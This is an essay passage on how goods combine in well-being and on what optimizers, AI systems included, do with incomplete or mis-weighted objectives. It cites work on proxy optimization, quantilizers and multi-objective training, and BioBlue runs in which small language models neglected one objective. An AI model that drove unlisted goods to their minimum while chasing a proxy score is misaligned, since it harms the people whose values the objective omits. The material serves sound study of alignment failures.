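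The preference for health seems to count against the view that people want only happiness, although some respondents may have doubted that an unhealthy life would stay happy. The choices don't show whether people want a balanced life. Suppose someone prefers a life with 8 units of happiness and 2 of health to one with 2 of happiness and 8 of health. She might like a life with 5 of each better than either, or less than both. Researchers would have to offer her the middle life as well to find out.

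In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and colleagues (2014) compiled a list of 136 aspects of well-being and had about 4,600 Americans choose between pairs of options that differed in several of them. They used the choices to estimate how much people cared about a small improvement in each aspect relative to the others. Aspects related to family, health, security, values, freedom, happiness and life satisfaction ranked highly.

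Some of these preferences may not concern the person's own well-being. A parent who would accept worse health so that her children could be happier may be making a sacrifice, and a desire theorist who counts only desires about one's own life would have to exclude that choice. The aspects also overlap. A better family life is likely to make a person happier and more satisfied, so adding up all the aspects could count the same benefit more than once.

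The estimates are rates of exchange for small changes, so they do not show how easily one good can replace another over a wider range. That depends on how the rate changes as people have more of one good and less of the other. Suppose people with equal amounts of friendship and health would trade them one for one, while those with four times as much friendship as health would give up two units of friendship for one of health. The square-root function is the member of the constant-elasticity family that fits this pattern.

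If the second group would still exchange the goods only one for one, the goods would be perfect substitutes, and if the rate were 4, the product would fit. But comparing the two groups could mislead, because people with a lot of friendship may have pursued it because they value it more. They would then be reluctant to give it up, which would make friendship and health look more like perfect substitutes than they are for any one person. Asking the same person about several starting points would be better, though she would have to imagine lives she has never led.

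## What an optimizer does with each structure

Surveys give only rough estimates of how people would trade one good for another. This matters most when someone has to specify the trade-offs for an optimizer, meaning a person, organisation or AI system that looks for the highest score on a stated objective. That objective may omit some goods or weight others wrongly. The resulting harm depends on how the goods combine and which combinations are possible.

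### Omitting a good

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can list only some of them. A robot maximizes a proxy objective that rises with every listed attribute and ignores the rest. Resources are limited, increasing any attribute uses more of them, and each attribute has a minimum level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. Suppose friendship is not on the list, and the robot stops while some friendship remains. It could still raise its score by removing a little more friendship and using the freed resources for something on the list, so it had not reached the highest score. This reasoning doesn't depend on how much friendship is worth, and they point out that the final state may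 not be bad.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the plain sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

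Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being. As it shifts attention towards revenue and engagement quality, the two goods in its proxy, true value rises from 16 to 20 when there are 5 units of each good. True value then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. The proxy score rises the whole time, from 2 to 14.1. The final result depends on how many of the four attributes the proxy includes.

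| Attributes in the proxy | Final amount of each | Final amount of the others | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | None omitted | 20 |

This loss occurs even though true value is just the sum of the goods. It comes from the curved constraint, because raising revenue from 7 units to 8 uses 15 units of the budget, while raising it from 0 to 1 uses only one. If the system could divide 20 units among the four goods at a constant rate, every division would have a true value of 20, and omitting a good would not reduce that value.

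The theorem also assumes that more of an omitted good always leaves fewer resources for the others. That isn't true of the researcher described earlier, whose time with friends makes her work more productive. An optimizer that counted only her achievement would still have her spend some time with friends, and her achievement and friendship would total 13.75, not far below the maximum of 15. But it would keep that time in her schedule only while nothing else raised her productivity as much.

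### When the loss has no limit

In a second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below whatever level we name, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough and a compactness condition holds. Roughly, the condition requires that the feasible states meeting any minimum standard of true value, however low, do not extend forever in any direction. Without compactness, there is no such guarantee.

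In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming), the philosopher Sven Neth gives a simpler example with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither amount can be negative, and the feasible states are those where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Each extra unit of a good therefore uses up twice as much of the limit of 20 as the one before. The best state has about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty.

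Suppose beauty could instead fall as low as −100. The optimizer would push it all the way down to gain less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, and the total would be about −95.7. With the straight-line budget x + y = 10, the same fall in beauty would allow 100 more units of happiness, and the total would still be 10.

The recommender example does not lead to unlimited losses of this kind. It squares every amount, so a negative amount of diversity would use up attention just as a positive one does, and the optimizer would gain nothing by going below zero.

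Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain when unlimited losses occur in terms of an attribute's sensitivity, which is the true value gained per unit of resource spent on it. If value and cost are both sums of separate contributions, and the cost of another unit never becomes negligible, compactness holds whenever each sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Sensitivity can fall because further units add less value (diminishing returns in value) or because they cost more (diminishing returns in causes). People's behaviour often doesn't show which of these is happening, and an optimizer with an incomplete objective can do the same damage in either case.

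### Neth's alternative to compactness

Neth's first objection to compactness is that it does not ensure that optimizing the proxy makes things worse. If the world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, maximizing happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds, but there is no loss because beauty cannot fall below zero. If the world started with 3 units of each, the same optimizer would lower the total from 6 to 4.25.

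The second objection is that compactness rules out any true value function with a lower limit. The formula 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)) converts the totals to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. The best state now scores 0.999 and the optimizer's choice 0.986. The optimizer makes the same mistake as before, but compactness no longer holds. Like the marginal-value test for complements, compactness depends on a scale that the ranking does not determine.

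He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the highest true value contains more than the minimum of some good the proxy omits. The state that maximizes the proxy then can't be the best one. Actual Balance holds if the world already has more than the minimum of some omitted good, and every feasible state with only the minimum of that good is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than we are now.

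In the example of happiness and beauty, Minimal Balance holds wherever we start. Actual Balance holds if we start with 3 units of each good but not if we start with 2. Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, so it still holds after the change of scale that makes compactness fail.

Neither condition requires an even spread to be good in itself, which is what "balance" has meant in earlier sections. Both can hold when true value is a plain sum, as they do here, and they can fail even when an omitted good has real value. For example, if true value is 1.1x + y and x + y = 10, the best choice is to put everything into x, so an objective that omits y does no harm.

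### Ten units again

The table below shows how much a missing good matters under different welfare functions. Someone has 10 units to divide between x and y, and the optimizer's objective omits y. The last column gives how much x a life with no y would need to be as good as a life with 5 units of each.

| True value | 5 units of each | 10 units of x, no y | x needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 10 | 10 | 10 |
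| √x + √y | 4.47 | 3.16 | 20 |
| (1 + x)(1 + y) | 36 | 11 | 35 |
| 5x/(x + 4) + 5y/(y + 4) | 5.56 | 3.57 | No amount |
| xy | 25 | 0 | No amount |
| min(x, y) | 5 | 0 | No amount |

If goods add up at equal weights, putting everything into one good loses nothing. If they combine as (1 + x)(1 + y), it gives 11, while an even split gives 36, a loss of 69 per cent. But log₂(1 + x) + log₂(1 + y) ranks the same lives in the same order and puts the loss at 33 per cent, so we can't conclude that the person loses exactly 69 per cent of her well-being. The last column avoids this problem because it depends only on the ranking.

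It also suggests a limit on Actual Balance, because a powerful optimizer might enlarge the budget as well as divide it. Under the square-root function, a person who starts with 5 units of each good would be better off with 21 units of x and no y. Under the function with ceilings, no amount of x could make up for the loss of y. So if an optimizer can keep increasing the goods on its list, Actual Balance continues to hold only if nothing else can fully make up for the absence of the omitted goods. Pluralists disagree about whether any good is like that.

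### Including every good at the wrong rate

A complete list of goods does not solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies tradeoff proxies, which rise with every attribute that people care about but may exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate. In the paper's example, people value 2a + b, where a and b are the amounts of two attributes, while an AI system maximizes a + 2b.

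They consider the frontier, the states where increasing any attribute means reducing another. According to their Theorem 6.1, if the possible amounts are bounded, some tradeoff proxy leads to a true value no higher than a given level exactly when some point on the frontier has a true value that low. So even the worst point on the frontier scores best on some proxy that counts every good.

One of their illustrations is an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can buy expensive ingredients for a few good meals or cheap ones for many bad meals. Under some objectives that increase with both quantity and satisfaction, it would serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

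The theorem proves only that such an objective exists, and Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have not estimated how likely training is to produce one. The proxy can also be any continuous function that rises with every good, so it may be very different from a sum with slightly wrong weights. Suppose true value is x + y and the frontier is the quarter-circle x² + y² = 100. Maximizing the proxy 2x + y gives about 8.9 units of x and 4.5 of y, for a total of 13.4, close to the best possible 14.1. Maximizing the proxy x + y²/40 gives 10 units of x and no y, for a total of 10, the lowest on the frontier. But this second proxy values each unit of y more than the last, and few people would write down such an objective.

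On a straight-line budget, the much more ordinary mistake of adding goods that are complements has the same result. If true value is (1 + x)(1 + y) and x + y = 10, an optimizer that maximizes x + 1.001y puts everything into y. No point on the budget line has a lower true value, even though the optimizer's weights are almost right.

Wrong weights do less damage if the proxy has the right shape. Suppose an optimizer has 10 units to divide between x and y. True value is 2√x + √y, but the optimizer maximizes √x + 2√y. It chooses 2 units of x and 8 of y, and achieves 80 per cent of the best possible value. With the same weights and no square roots, it would put all 10 units into y and achieve 50 per cent.

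### Agreed goods, disputed weights

People may agree on a list of goods and disagree about how much each is worth. Suppose one view values a life at 2x + y and another at x + 2y. An optimizer has 10 units to divide, 60 per cent credence in the view that favours x and 40 per cent in the view that favours y. Its average objective is

0.6(2x + y) + 0.4(x + 2y) = 1.6x + 1.4y,

so it puts all 10 units into x. By the standards of the view that favours x, the result is perfect, with a score of 20. The view that favours y gives it 10, half of what was possible.

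With square roots, the two views are 2√x + √y and √x + 2√y, and the average is 1.6√x + 1.4√y. The split that maximizes the average is about 5.7 units of x and 4.3 of y. The view that favours x loses about 3 per cent of its best possible value, and the view that favours y loses about 7 per cent.

The square roots also make the result less sensitive to the credences. If credence in the view that favours x fell from 51 to 49 per cent, the linear optimizer would move all 10 units from x to y, while the optimizer with square roots would move less than 0.14 units.

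Averaging the two views requires a common scale. If we multiply every score on the view that favours y by ten, that view's ranking of lives stays the same, but the linear optimizer now puts everything into y. With square roots the effect is smaller, but the best split still changes to about 2.7 and 7.3.

There is an argument that the linear optimizer's choice is correct if returns really are linear, even though it looks like a failure. Suppose a supporter of each view has to agree on a rule before they know which view will get the higher credence, and each view has an even chance. Giving everything to the favoured view then has an expected value of 15 for each supporter, the average of 20 and 10. An even split also gives each of them 15. If dividing effort wastes some of it, both should prefer to give everything to the favoured view.

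With square-root utilities, the extreme rule has an expected value of 4.7 for each supporter and an even split gives 6.7, so both should reject the extreme rule. On this argument, people who fear that an optimizer will go to extremes already believe that goods have diminishing returns, even if they write down linear objectives.

The argument is a good reason not to treat every extreme choice as a mistake, but people can fear extremes for other reasons. Someone who thinks that true value is (1 + x)(1 + y) should also fear the corner, even though each further unit of x adds the same amount when y is fixed. Someone else might accept linear returns but suspect that the optimizer's credences are wrong or that it has left out the correct view. A cautious person might reject the gamble between 20 and 10 because she dislikes risk.

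### Limiting the damage

If the objective is incomplete, one remedy is to stop the optimizer from changing anything the objective omits. In the happiness and beauty example, suppose we start with 3 units of each and keep beauty fixed. Maximizing happiness then raises it to about 3.58, which brings the total from 6 to 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard to arrange, because the optimizer would have to leave alone a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

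Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest changing the proxy regularly. In the recommender example, when the system has 1 unit of revenue and 7 of diversity, a little more attention adds seven times as much value if it goes to revenue rather than diversity, so value is more sensitive to revenue. A proxy that includes revenue is useful then, but not once the two sensitivities are equal. They prove that if people keep choosing the most and least sensitive attributes as the proxy, and everything else stays fixed, the system approaches the best state. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they value, but this method requires them to know how much every attribute matters in every state.

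His own suggestion is to stop optimizing when things start to get worse. In the recommender example, this would stop the system at its peak of 20. People would only have to notice whether true value is rising or falling, but he accepts that even this can be difficult when the harm is delayed or has several possible causes.

Cross and colleagues recommend research into quantilizers, systems that choose at random from the best options instead of always taking the best one. A quantilizer limits the harm from a bad objective but doesn't supply the information the objective lacks. Suppose true value is (1 + x)(1 + y), x + y = 10, and the objective counts only x. A quantilizer that chooses evenly among the top tenth of possible splits has an average true value of 15.7, compared with 11 for a maximizer. If it chooses from the top half, the average is 27.7, the same as choosing at random from all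 the splits, because the objective ranks them by x alone and true value is symmetrical between the two goods.

Another possibility is to look for a better objective. Neth calls the gap in value between the best possible state and the state the proxy ranks highest the ideal proxy loss. In his example it is about 2.4 units, so finding and maximizing the true objective is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than that. The loss is zero when goods are perfect substitutes at the rate at which people can exchange them, and large when they are strong complements. Deciding how much effort to put into measuring goods therefore requires some idea of how they combine.

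### Language models with several objectives

Developers often give language models more than one objective, such as being helpful and being harmless. According to *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026), several existing methods combine such objectives into a single reward with a weighted sum. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) calls fixed weights fundamentally limited. The paper presents a method for training models to answer correctly while using tools such as search engines efficiently, and reports a better trade-off between these two aims than earlier methods.

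An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. This standard rules out waste, but many different outcomes can meet it. Every division of 10 units between x and y is Pareto-optimal, even one that gives all 10 to x or all 10 to y, so the developer still needs a rule for combining the objectives. Multiplying them, as the Flourishing AI Benchmark does with its seven dimensions, discourages a model from neglecting any objective on the list but does not protect objectives that were left off it.

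*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models keep two objectives in balance when the rewards favour it. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each completed ten runs of 100 steps. In one test, the model had up to 10 units to divide between objectives A and B at each step. The running totals started at 110 for A and 120 for B. The reward for each objective rose with the logarithm of its total, and a separate penalty grew with the gap between the totals. The model saw every reward and penalty but never a combined score.

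Both models tended to maximize one objective and neglect the other. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gradually gave A more until the totals were almost equal at step 7. It then kept increasing A's share, and from step 11 it gave A all 10 units. The final totals were 1,076 for A and 154 for the other objective. The logarithmic rewards over the run add up to about 254, compared with about 337 if the totals had ended equal. At the last step, the reward for A was less than 1 point and the penalty for imbalance was 460.

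When Pihlakas and Kuriakose added a hint that the model needed to balance the objectives, performance improved but did not become reliable. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini started by giving 5 units each to objectives A and B, then shifted one unit at a time from A to B. By step 6 it was giving everything to B, and was still doing so at step 100. In a better run, Claude 3.5 Haiku alternated between an even split and a slight preference for A, and ended with 659 and 571.

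They suggest that training might encourage models to add rewards linearly, which would make corner solutions attractive. This doesn't fit their test very well, because the rewards already had diminishing returns. A model that added them up would have kept the totals close together. If the models instead added the raw amounts, every way of dividing the 10 units would have been equally good, so the models would have had no reason to prefer a corner.

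Another of their explanations, that models may repeat or extend patterns in their own earlier actions, fits these runs better. A sequence such as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 is easy to continue, whatever the rewards. A different test also supports this explanation. The model had to keep two independent quantities near a target of 100, and it didn't need to sacrifice one for the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept one quantity on target while it raised the other to more than 11,000. Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to control.

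These results are too limited to show how common the problem is. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected runs to illustrate types of failure, without average scores, and some runs succeeded throughout. They tested only two small models, which much more capable systems have since replaced. Other evaluations may miss such failures, because *Assessing Sovereignty in Multi-Agent Collaborations* argues that tests of groups of language-model agents rely mainly on single scores that do not capture several competing objectives. Pihlakas and Kuriakose plan a further test in which the objectives are complementary goods.
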